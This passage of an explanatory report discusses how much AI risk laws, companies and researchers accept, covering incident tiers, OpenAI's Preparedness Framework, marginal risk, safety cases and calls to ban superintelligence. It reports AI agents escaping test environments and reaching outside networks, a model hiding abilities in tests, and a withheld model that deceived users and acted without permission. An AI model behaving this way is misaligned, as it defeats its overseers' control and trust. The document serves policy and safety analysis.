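Zero is more plausible for the top row because grave events are much rarer per use than minor ones. Full reporting in the lower rows would also preserve information about incidents that people tend to withhold under a single zero target, as they did in some workplaces with safety bonuses. If Anthropic had faced a penalty for every incident, it would have had a strong reason not to open those 141,006 records. Aviation protects pilots who promptly report mistakes, and AI developers could receive similar protection unless they hide an incident or ignore repeated warnings.

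Even a record with no incidents could not verify the top row, and the first failure might leave no chance to correct it. The target therefore has to work as a design rule that no single mistake by a person, program or contractor can lead to a grave event. That requires several barriers that fail independently. OpenAI's package store broke that independence because it carried the agents' messages, gave them a route to the internet and later a way into OpenAI's own network. OpenAI now plans several separate layers of protection. This is the right principle, but nobody outside the company has shown that the layers will fail independently when an agent is searching for a weakness they share.

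People would dispute which row an event belongs in. Boeing classed a fault in MCAS as "major" when it turned out to be catastrophic, and an AI developer would have a similar incentive to choose a lower row. Classifying events by what could plausibly have happened, as well as by what did, would reduce the effect of luck. AISI said that in several of its cases the margin between failure and success was "narrow" and depended on people's vigilance. If the maintainer had accepted the malicious code, the agent's conduct would have been the same but the harm could have been far greater. But almost any escape could plausibly have led to something terrible, so regulators would need written criteria, such as which systems the agent had reached and whether anyone could still have stopped it.

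The tiers also need a rule for stopping early, since an organisation that waits for a grave event has already missed its target. OpenAI has adopted a rule for the most severe alerts under which staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If that rule had been applied on 27 June, it would probably have halted the test two weeks before agents reached Hugging Face's servers. It would also stop some harmless work, and whether staff keep following it after a long run of false alarms will depend on how much work the company is willing to lose.

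## Laws and company frameworks: how much AI risk is accepted now

No AI law in force requires zero risk or sets a numerical limit on risk. Legislators have mostly let developers decide how much risk to accept and asked them to explain how they decide.

### What the laws require

The EU AI Act bans a few uses of AI, such as social scoring. For uses it classes as high-risk, such as screening job applicants, developers must reduce the residual risk to a level "judged to be acceptable". This duty will not apply before December 2027.

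A separate part of the Act covers the most capable general-purpose models. A developer that signs the EU's Code of Practice agrees to write its own acceptance criteria for each systemic risk, such as help with biological weapons or loss of control over a model. The criteria are normally measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that the model has not reached. The developer must justify the criteria, leave a safety margin, and continue developing or selling the model only if it finds the risks acceptable. Regulators can challenge its reasoning, but the Code sets no common limit, so two companies could sign it and accept very different risks.

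California's SB 53 counts a risk as catastrophic only if it is "foreseeable and material" and a single incident could cause 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

The law requires large developers to publish a framework for dealing with such risks, but it does not forbid them to take those risks. As written, the act would let a company accept a 1% annual chance of catastrophe as long as it described its approach honestly and followed it. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, note that a company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although it is unclear what would count as a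 violation. The fine gives companies a reason to keep their frameworks vague, because vague promises are harder to break.

New York came closest to setting a limit. The RAISE Act, as legislators passed it in 2025, would have barred large developers from deploying a model that created "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". It defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. The ban would still have allowed some risk, since courts usually decide what is unreasonable by weighing the danger against the burden of avoiding it. The final act follows California's approach instead and appears to have dropped the ban.

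### Capability thresholds

Developers' safety policies mostly rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of AI ability that trigger extra safeguards. Testing what a model can do is far easier than estimating how often someone will use it to do harm. METR proposed such policies in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have published one.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework v2*, from April 2025, works like this:

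1. OpenAI chooses which dangers to track. A danger qualifies if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could already do, and either sudden or irreversible. The company tracks biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that improves itself.
2. It defines two levels for each danger. A model at the High level could make an existing route to severe harm easier, and one at the Critical level could open a route that did not exist before. In hacking, a High model might automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. A Critical one could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help.
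3. Staff test the model and write a Capabilities Report on whether it has crossed a threshold.
4. If it has, they write a Safeguards Report on the protections and how well they work. A High model needs these before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development.
5. A group of staff called the Safety Advisory Group reads both reports, assesses the residual risk and makes a recommendation, as OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains. The company's leadership then decides, and a committee of the board oversees the process.

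In the last step, OpenAI accepts or rejects the risk based on whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". The framework attaches no probability to "sufficiently", so nobody outside OpenAI can compare a model's risk with a numerical limit. For aircraft, the FAA does set such a limit, and a manufacturer whose system has a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour knows that it has exceeded the limit by a factor of 1,000.

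GPT-6 Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach Critical, the company's highest risk level, in hacking. In August, before OpenAI was sure of the classification, it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. OpenAI confirmed the classification on 1 September and, rather than withhold the model, began releasing it two days later with advanced hacking requests blocked for ordinary users.

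The framework also covers only severe harm, which it defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. An accident that killed 500 people would be a catastrophe under Californian law but would fall below that threshold. OpenAI covers its legal duties in a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which uses the term "systemic risk" for both the Californian and European definitions.

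In late 2026, OpenAI suggested basing shared thresholds partly on perplexity, as part of a proposal to limit how far AI may surpass people. A company would have to prove that its safeguards were adequate before a model crossed each threshold. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, and lower is better. A model with a perplexity of 10 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words.

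Perplexity is easy to calculate, but it is a less direct indicator of potential harm than a hacking test. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that perplexity figures from different laboratories are hard to compare and don't capture the gains from letting a model reason step by step. OpenAI calculated its published figures with internal code, so outsiders can't check them.

### Marginal risk

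A company can also judge a model by how much danger it adds to what is already available:

marginal risk = risk if the company releases the model − risk if it does not

This question makes sense for a single decision. If anyone can already download a model that explains how to carry out an attack, a second company prevents little harm by withholding the same explanation. Its customers would lose a useful product, and attackers would use the first model.

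Problems arise when many companies ask the same question one after another, because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. Suppose the annual chance of a catastrophic attack starts at 1%, and every developer allows a new model to raise that chance by at most a tenth of its current level. Suppose also that each new model raises it by the full tenth.

| Models released | Annual chance of an attack | Increase from the latest model | Increase since the start |
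|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1% | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 1.6% | 10% | 61% |
| 10 | 2.6% | 10% | 159% |
| 20 | 6.7% | 10% | 573% |

Every model passes the test, but after 20 releases the risk is almost seven times as high. A fixed limit for each model, like HSE's limit for each nuclear plant, would also let the total risk rise, but by the same amount each time. The marginal rule allows larger increases as the existing risk grows.

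The numbers are invented, and real risk might not rise this way, because defenders also get better tools and a new model may replace an old one instead of adding to its risk. But the marginal test alone would not show whether total risk was rising or falling.

One remedy is to keep the starting point fixed, as SB 53 does for information. A developer can disregard the danger of what its model tells people if they could find much the same information in a source other than a foundation model, the kind of general-purpose AI model the law regulates. A company therefore can't defend dangerous instructions on the grounds that a competitor's chatbot also gives them.

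OpenAI's framework is more permissive. *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025) reported that the company might change its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The framework allows this only if the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and OpenAI would have to announce it and remain more protective than the competitor. A less careful competitor could therefore still lead OpenAI to lower its requirements, though not to the competitor's level. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure risk relative to competitors, and warned that this could weaken standards across the industry.

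### Should there be a number?

Koessler and colleagues made the fullest early case for numerical limits in 2024. They argued that a stated limit would make it harder for a company to decide what risk is acceptable after seeing the test results, when it already wants to release the model. It would also help companies spend their safety budgets where they reduce risk most, and leave them free to switch to better safeguards as these appeared, as long as the risk stayed below the limit.

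Koessler and colleagues also saw serious problems. Risk estimates for AI are very unreliable, and a company that must keep its estimate below a limit has a reason to produce a low one. A general-purpose model has so many uses that analysts can't easily add up its harms and benefits. Someone must also decide how to weigh those benefits against deaths, how much to spend on safeguards, and how cautious to be when the estimates are poor. They thought regulators had the most legitimate claim to set the limit.

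They recommended using a risk threshold mainly to work out where the capability thresholds should be. An invented example shows how this could work. Suppose society will accept at most a one-in-10,000 annual increase in the chance of a biological attack. Analysts guess that 100 people a year would attempt one with a model's help, and that a model with a certain level of skill would raise each person's chance of success by one in 100,000. The increase is then about

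100 × 1/100,000 = 1 in 1,000 a year

This is ten times the limit, so that level of skill becomes a capability threshold. A model that reaches it needs safeguards that remove at least 90% of the added risk.

The answer depends heavily on the guess about attackers. If ten people a year would try, the model needs no safeguards, but if 1,000 would, the safeguards must remove 99% of the added risk. A company that wanted to release its model quickly could choose the lower figure, and nobody could easily prove it wrong, which is a good reason not to use the calculation as a pass-or-fail test. But a company that sets a capability threshold without any calculation still assumes some number of people would misuse the model, and outsiders can't see that number.

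At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 AI companies promised to set thresholds beyond which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable". Stelling and colleagues, most of them at the research group SaferAI, scored the twelve frameworks that companies had since published against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. In the third version of their paper, Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%.

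Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, usually because it relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. A company that adopted the best features of every framework would raise its overall score to 51%. It would score 75% on governance but only 28% on risk analysis and evaluation, the part that includes setting a tolerance.

These scores measure written commitments, which may not match how careful a company is in practice. The criteria also come from a framework that one of the researchers had helped propose. But the scoring is unlikely to explain the finding about risk tolerance, since anyone can check whether a document contains a measurable limit.

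Two years after Koessler and colleagues' paper, researchers still had not agreed on how to set a risk threshold. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) list setting risk criteria and deciding whether a risk is acceptable among the areas with unresolved problems. They separate the problems into unsolved scientific questions, conflicts between AI practice and established risk management, and agreed measures that companies have not carried out. They deliberately propose no solutions, but they note that most AI risk standards were written for systems with a single narrow purpose, whose uses and failures are easier to list in advance.

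### The charge of unjustified confidence

Joe Collman, Joe Rogero and William Brewer made a harsher criticism in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* (2025). The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, published the paper, but the three did not write on its behalf. They reviewed five companies' frameworks and found that none stated how much residual risk the company would accept or described a process for producing probabilities.

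Collman and colleagues argue that the frameworks treat whatever the company has not thought of as if it were safe. Anthropic, for example, said it would make a "compelling case" that no danger it had left out posed a substantial risk. Yet it excluded highly persuasive AI from its commitments because it did not understand the danger well enough. They object that not understanding a danger is no evidence that it is small.

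They make a similar point about tests. If a model fails to carry out an attack in a test, the testers may have used it badly, or the model may have hidden its ability. A company that relies on a capability threshold needs to know the most a model can do, but tests establish only a minimum. A partial defence may also do little to stop an attacker who keeps looking for gaps.

Their remedy is to publish estimates of the total risk, including a figure for unknown dangers, even if the figure is a guess. Publishing a guess doesn't mean relying on it to approve a model, so it need not repeat the false precision of Compton's three in a million or of Boeing's estimate for its batteries. If a company published its estimate of how many people would try to misuse a model, biologists and police forces could challenge it. Koessler and colleagues' worry about artificially low estimates applies mainly when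 a company can get permission to go ahead by producing a low number.

The criticism is weaker where it assumes that an honest estimate would show continued development to be reckless. Whether it is reckless depends on how likely a disaster is, which the estimate is supposed to establish. The review also used OpenAI's 2023 framework. The later version is more specific about safeguards but does not state an acceptable probability either.

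Lehane (2026), writing for OpenAI in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, acknowledged that frontier laboratories "largely set their own rules" and called for mandatory federal standards. He said OpenAI would slow or stop work on systems it could not sufficiently safeguard if continuing would pose "an unacceptable safety risk", but he did not say how large a risk would be unacceptable. He also argued that waiting for a perfect policy was more dangerous than starting with an imperfect one.

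David Robinson, who helped draft OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, left the company and wrote in *The Atlantic* that AI companies were "not being nearly careful enough". According to People Matters' *Former OpenAI safety employee warns company culture is failing to keep pace*, he blamed a culture of rushing from one launch to the next more than any particular rule. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down.

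### Pauses and a withheld model

In 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for completing tasks) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer while it gathered "more evidence of alignment", as Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reported. It also expanded its monitoring, which adds about 20% to the computing power needed for the monitored activity.

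On 20 September an OpenAI model in training found a gap in the network settings, gained limited access to the internet and queried a public chatbot. OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. Its Preparedness Framework defines severe harm in terms of thousands of casualties, but in practice the company was responding to much smaller events.

The following week OpenAI abandoned the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by the commentator thezvi, quotes an interview with Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, who said the model was worse than GPT-6 Astra in two respects. It was more deceptive, and did not always tell users truthfully what it had done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools when that might be unsafe.

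OpenAI compared the new model with its predecessor, which is a stricter use of marginal reasoning than the one in its framework. If every new model had to behave at least as well as the last, the rate of misbehaviour per task could not rise. The number of incidents could still rise, because people might give the new model more tasks. A more capable model can also do more damage each time it misbehaves. The comparison also doesn't show that the older model, which stayed on sale, was safe enough.

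Altman described the decision as normal business, since the model would not have been good for users. If so, the case is weak evidence that OpenAI would withhold a model that customers liked but that carried a small chance of disaster.

### Safety cases

On the day news of the withheld model broke, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documents, ideally safety cases, before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Safety cases are a more demanding standard than capability thresholds, under which a company adds safeguards once tests show that a model is dangerous. A company making a safety case has to show that going ahead is safe, so missing evidence counts against the project.

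Stelling and colleagues describe three kinds of argument a developer can make in a safety case for AI: that the model is unable to cause the harm, that safeguards would stop it, or that it is unlikely to try. OpenAI could not easily use the first argument for Astra's hacking, because the model had reached the Critical level. The Hugging Face break-in and the September escape weakened the second, and the test results for GPT-6.1 Astra weakened the third for that model. A sound case would probably need to combine the arguments and include evidence that the safeguards work even if the model tries to get round them.

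According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, under OpenAI's proposed guidelines the head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist would each review the case, and each could veto the run. Managers in charge of a run would answer for its safety in their performance reviews. If nobody responded to an urgent alert in time, the run would pause automatically. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* adds that developers should store agents' transcripts where nobody can alter them and track whether models can tell they are being tested.

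The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not a model's use inside the company or its release to customers. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it can't yet make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. Thezvi would also count an attempt to break the rules as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it or the model gave up on its own.

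A safety case can also become a formality. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Contractors had recently completed a safety case for the type. An official review found that it was full of errors and that the people involved had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway. The vetoes in OpenAI's guidelines offer some protection against this, but all three people who would hold them work for a company that loses money when a run stops.

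In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described how these standards were working in practice. The company relies on training models to behave well, isolating them, blocking dangerous actions and monitoring what they do. Its frontier training environments no longer have live internet access, and a central control can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds. Staff can still give a model wider access once the company starts using it internally, and safety then depends more on the model's behaviour and on monitoring. OpenAI said requiring stronger evidence of alignment would slow its releases.

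The company has also begun to let outsiders check some of this evidence. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire would get access to internal models and systems. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. The same week, California sued OpenAI, alleging 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. A court may therefore have to decide whether the company's precautions were good enough, as the Court of Appeal did for Britain's coal mines in 1949.

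### Promises to pause and a common standard

Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pausing if a model needed safeguards that it could not provide. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped its promise to pause in cases where it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Collman and colleagues noticed that it had already removed a related promise to plan its finances for a pause.

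Anthropic reasoned that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace. This again applies the idea of marginal risk, now to a whole company. The argument may be correct for any one company, but if all the leading developers accept it, none of them will stop, even if they all believe the risk is too high. Anthropic later delayed the initial training of new frontier models by six weeks, which it said was unrelated to any safety incident. The company can still choose to slow down, but outsiders have less basis for predicting when it will.

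A shared rule could solve this problem because no company would fall behind its competitors by obeying it. In September, OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). The companies reportedly plan to call it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) and to model it on FINRA, which regulates American stockbrokers (Stan, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, 2026).

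李 reports in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* that SAFA would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting incidents, accredit auditors and work out how companies should carry out their existing promises. It would also decide which models are advanced enough to need assessment. The founders had not agreed whether SAFA should test models itself. They did not expect the first assessments to include Meta or most developers of open models, and some people in the industry feared that SAFA would make it harder for smaller companies to compete.

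The plan is weaker than the comparison with FINRA suggests. American law requires most stockbrokers to join FINRA, and a federal agency supervises FINRA and can overturn its decisions. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies intended to set up SAFA without government oversight. A developer that disliked SAFA's standards could then refuse to join, and the members would have the same reason to keep going that Anthropic gave in February.

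## Calls to prohibit superintelligence until it is shown to be safe

The standards that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are drafting would let developers keep building while they improve their safeguards. In October 2025 a large group of scientists and public figures instead called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, AI that far exceeds people at nearly all mental work. The ban would last until most scientists agreed that developers could build it "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supported doing so. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, organised their Statement on Superintelligence.

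Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) lists the AI pioneer Hinton, the prince and the political strategist Steve Bannon among the signatories of a call to ban superintelligence. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, later counted more than 50,000 signatures, including five from Nobel laureates. One signatory stressed in Asia Times that the call was for a global ban. An open letter in 2023 had asked only for a temporary pause.

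### Who would have to prove what

No law in force requires a company to prove that a model is safe before training it. Most proposals in the US Congress would not add that requirement, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The Frontier Act, which a Republican and a Democrat introduced in July 2026, would let the commerce secretary suspend a company's work, but only after officials found that it presented an "imminent catastrophic risk".

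The statement reverses this burden of proof, as the Wingspread statement did for environmental hazards. If nobody knows whether superintelligence is safe, the prohibition stays. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went further in September 2026, when they announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently. Only a new law could lift their ban, even if superintelligence were shown to be safe.

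The scope of both proposals depends on what counts as superintelligence. Bloomberg describes it as AI vastly more capable than humans, which no company has built. The definition in the summary of the Sanders and Casar bill includes systems that "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities". Models already on sale do that on some tasks, so a court would have to decide how many tasks are enough for a system to be covered.

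### What evidence could lift the prohibition

Nobody can test a superintelligence the way an aircraft maker flies a prototype with a test crew, because the test would require building one, which the statement would forbid. Physicists faced a similar problem with colliders, but they could cite billions of years of cosmic rays causing comparable collisions without disaster, and there is no such natural record for superintelligence.

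The evidence would therefore have to come from theory and from weaker systems. Researchers might explain why a training method reliably produces the goals its designers intended, or learn to read a model's internal workings well enough to catch it deceiving them. They could also build a long record of controlling less capable models. On its own, that record would be the weakest evidence of the three, because a model that behaves well while people can stop it may behave differently once they can't.

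Scientists would also have to agree on how much risk is acceptable. If "safely" means with no risk, no evidence could lift the prohibition. If it means with risk below some limit, the statement doesn't give that limit, and a consensus wouldn't necessarily supply one. Suppose 95% of experts thought superintelligence had no chance of causing extinction within a year, and the other 5% put the chance at 10%. Most people would call that a broad consensus, but the average estimate would be 0.5%, far above any limit that safety researchers have proposed.

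The second condition, public support, is easier to measure. In a poll released with the statement, 64% of respondents thought that superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe, and 5% favoured fast development with little regulation, according to a comment under plex's *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025). This condition would also let the public reject a perfectly controllable superintelligence for reasons other than safety, such as not wanting to lose their work to it. Requiring public support answers Governor Pritzker's question about who may accept a risk for everyone, although a poll in one country can't establish support in the rest of the world.

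### How small a chance is small enough?

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who signed the statement, proposes a limit on extinction risk in *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (2025). He argues that if society accepts a one-in-10-million annual chance of a nuclear meltdown, the limit for extinction should be between one in 100 million and one in a billion.

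He starts from a strict limit, 1,000 times lower than the American benchmark for core damage of one in 10,000 a year for each reactor. He then lowers it by a factor of only 10 to 100, which is lenient because extinction would kill millions of times as many people as any reactor accident has. Kent, who reduced his limit for colliders in proportion to the number of deaths, arrived at one in 10^15 a year.

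The table compares these figures by multiplying each by a world population of 8.2 billion.

| Figure | Status | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10^15 a year | Kent's limit for colliders | Fewer than 0.00001 a year |
| 1 in a billion to 1 in 100 million a year | Russell's limit for AI | 8 to 82 a year |
| 3 in a million, once | Limit attributed to Compton | About 25,000 |
| 10% by the end of the decade | Unacceptable, according to Altman | 820 million |

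Russell has given different figures for how far the industry exceeds his limit. In 2025 he said that AI systems were 100,000 to a million times too dangerous. Mint's *AI pioneer Stuart Russell warns of catastrophic risks at New Delhi summit* (2026) reported him saying in February 2026 that the industry was off by a factor of 10 to 50 million. Part of the difference may come from mixing annual and total risks. A 10% chance of extinction is 10 million times his limit of one in 100 million per year if the 10% is an annual risk, but only about a million times the limit if it is spread over a decade. Either way, a 10% risk is so far above the limit that the conclusion doesn't depend on a precise estimate.

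Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who helped found the Future of Life Institute, wants each company to calculate its own "Compton constant", the chance of losing control of a superintelligence. PC Gamer quotes him as saying "It's not enough to say 'we feel good about it'" and reports that his own calculations gave about 90%.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, a paper Tegmark co-wrote, show what such a calculation can be based on. They had AI models play games in which one model tried to outwit another that was supervising it, and they extrapolated the results to stronger models. For the same gap in ability, the calculated chance that supervision would succeed ranged from 9% in a role-played escape to 52% in a debate. The researchers acknowledge that acting out an escape is very different from escaping. Their method is useful for comparing ways to supervise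 a model, but it can't yet show that a company has met a limit like Russell's.

Altman said in October 2026 that a 10% chance of AI destroying humanity by the end of the decade would be unacceptable, and that OpenAI had not taken such a risk and would not, Mint reported. He has not chosen a lower limit. He also doubts that anyone could estimate the chance of extinction, so it is hard to see how he knows that OpenAI has stayed below 10%.

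Paul Christiano, who helped invent a standard method of training chatbots with human feedback, is much less confident. When he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September 2026, he wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not "currently on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level", according to Mint. In lectures that November, published by Christiano and Wiblin, he said that if developers built AI in the fastest and easiest way, the chance of an AI takeover would be "something like a coin flip". He expects them to be more careful, but still thinks the risk is "exceptionally high".

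Christiano uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems control what happens on Earth and nobody can stop them. He thinks many people might die, but he isn't estimating the chance that everyone would. This distinction matters less for Russell's limit than for Altman's. If only one takeover in 1,000 led to extinction, a 50% chance of a takeover would mean a one-in-2,000 chance of extinction. That is far below Altman's 10%, but thousands of times more than Russell would allow in a year.

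### What the estimates rest on

Christiano says his figure is a subjective opinion. He knows of no quantitative model that could produce it, and no set of past cases similar enough to provide a rate. The same is true of the figures executives give in interviews. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance of AI causing catastrophic harm to humanity at 25%, Elon Musk at 20% and Google's Sundar Pichai at 10%. These figures don't share a definition of catastrophe or a deadline. Russell's claim that some engineers privately say 60% or 70% is second-hand.

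An estimate of extinction risk from superintelligence usually combines several judgements: how soon developers will build it, whether its goals will conflict with people's, whether it could defeat attempts to stop it, and whether human extinction would follow if it did. Suppose one person gives each of the last three a 50% chance, and another gives each a 10% chance. Assuming superintelligence is built, the first person's estimate of the chance of extinction is 12.5% and the second's is 0.1%. Their estimates differ by a factor of 125, although they differ by a factor of only five on each judgement.

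Some of these judgements draw on recent incidents. Christiano argues that the Hugging Face break-in followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would, except that the agents did not see people as obstacles or try to seize power generally. Others could reasonably give those two exceptions the most weight. Sarah Erfani, a computer scientist who spoke on the same panel as Russell in February, considered the risks serious but did not expect catastrophe within five years.

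Fields Medalist Timothy Gowers joined the advisory panel of a new AI safety institute partly because he doesn't know how worried to be. Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, points out that reducing the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points would save more than eight million lives on average. People can judge such a reduction worthwhile without knowing the total risk, but it is harder to know whether a particular piece of research achieves it.

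Experience can't settle the question. By the rule of three, showing that the annual risk is below one in 100 million would take 300 million years without an extinction. Even much larger risks are hard to tell apart from a short record. Someone who considers a 10% annual chance of extinction and a 0.1% chance equally likely should still give the higher figure a 47% chance of being right after a year without extinction. Researchers can check forecasts of smaller events, such as how often agents escape from tests, but a good forecaster of escapes might still be wrong about extinction.

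This is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to use a numerical limit as a pass-or-fail test than for the statement's supporters, who don't claim to know the risk. They need only show that there is a plausible route to disaster and that nobody has ruled it out.

### A duty to act under international law

Some lawyers argue that governments already have a duty to act on this uncertainty. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, build the case in four steps:

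1. There is no scientific consensus on how likely AI is to cause human extinction, but experts generally agree that the chance is above zero.
2. As in the Rio Declaration, the precautionary principle does not let that uncertainty justify delay when the harm could be irreversible.
3. The precautionary principle is a general principle of international law, so it applies to states even if no AI treaty mentions it.
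4. The right to life requires states to protect people from threats as well as to refrain from killing them. States must therefore regulate AI to reduce the risk of extinction.

The third step is the most open to dispute. In 1998 the World Trade Organization's judges declined to decide whether precaution had become a general rule of international law. In 2011 judges at the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea saw a trend in that direction, which suggests that precaution had not yet fully become one.

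The fourth step has better support. The United Nations committee that oversees the main treaty on civil and political rights interprets the right to life as covering threats that governments can reasonably foresee. A threat isn't foreseeable just because its probability is above zero, since many imaginable disasters have some chance of happening. But the lawyers also cite a 2022 survey in which more than a third of AI researchers thought that AI could trigger a catastrophe at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. The survey is stronger evidence of foreseeability than the absence of proof that AI is safe.

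Even if the argument succeeds, it supports a duty to regulate, but not necessarily a duty to prohibit. A government could claim to comply by requiring tests and shutdown controls. Druzin and colleagues say that existing laws, including the EU AI Act, do not directly address the risk of extinction. The EU's Code of Practice now covers loss of control, which narrows that gap. Enforcement would also be difficult because the United States, where most of the leading developers are based, has ratified the treaty but does not let individuals complain to the committee about violations.

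### What a prohibition would cost

Daniel Castro and Michael McLaughlin argued against precaution in *Ten Ways the Precautionary Principle Undermines Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank partly funded by technology companies. They argued that if governments restrict AI because of harms that might never happen, people will miss out on better medicine, safer transport and higher incomes, and countries that hold back will fall behind those that don't. They preferred to let companies innovate and to deal with specific problems as they appear.

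Their argument works best for harms that people can put right. If a hiring program discriminates, a regulator can order the company to fix it and compensate the applicants, but nobody could undo an extinction. A ban on superintelligence would also leave existing AI in use, so people would lose only the extra benefit of superintelligence over the AI they would otherwise have.

John McGinnis, an American law professor, argued in *Accelerating AI* (2010) that governments could not verify a global ban, because a country could hide programmers and computers far more easily than a nuclear plant. A ban would then restrain the countries that obeyed it and leave the most dangerous ones in the lead. He wanted the US government to support research into AI that would be safe for people, rather than prohibit the technology.

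Verification is probably easier now than McGinnis expected. Training the most capable models takes very large data centres full of specialised chips that only a few companies can make. Inspectors could look for these data centres, though better training methods might eventually let developers build a dangerous model with much less equipment.

The value of winning the race also depends on whether the winner can control what it builds. If American and Chinese superintelligences were equally likely to escape control, stopping in America alone would not remove the danger, but racing would only change which country's system might escape. The argument for racing also requires that the leading country would be more careful, and that it could stay careful while trying to keep its lead.

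### Models that accept a real chance of extinction

Economists have tried to compare the benefits of AI with the risk of extinction. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), Charles Jones of Stanford University considers a society that can run advanced AI for as long as it likes and then switch it off. Each year the AI runs, average consumption grows by a proportion g and humanity has a probability δ of going extinct. Both the growth and the danger end when the society switches the AI off.

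The society should continue as long as another year's growth is worth more than the lives it puts at risk. Let v be the value of a year of life, measured in multiples of a year's consumption. The AI should keep running while

v < g/δ

Jones takes v to be about 6 today. With growth of 10% a year and a 1% annual risk, g/δ is 10, which is higher than v, so the society should start. As people get richer, extra consumption adds less to their lives and they have more to lose, so v rises. When v reaches 10, the society should stop. How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value.

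| Value of each doubling of consumption | Years of AI | Consumption at the end | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same as the last doubling | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| Half the last | 4.5 | 1.6 times | 4% |
| A quarter of the last | 2.4 | 1.3 times | 2% |

All three rows use the same growth rate and annual risk, but in the first row a one-in-three chance of killing everyone is acceptable. The results differ only because of an assumption about how much very rich people gain from becoming richer. The estimate of risk matters just as much. If the annual risk δ is 2% instead of 1%, g/δ falls to 5, which is below 6, and the society should never start the AI.

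Jones finds that people might accept a much larger risk if AI also helped them live longer. They would then be accepting a risk of death from AI in return for a lower risk of death from other causes, so the declining value of extra money would no longer limit how much risk they would take.

Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who worked with Tegmark on collider risks, develops this idea in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise kill the patient, since everyone now alive will eventually die without some great advance in medicine. Suppose people have 40 years left on average, and a safe superintelligence would keep their risk of death as low as a healthy young adult's, which would give them about 1,400 years. If P is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone at once, building it increases their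 expected years of life when

(1 − P) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any P below about 97%.

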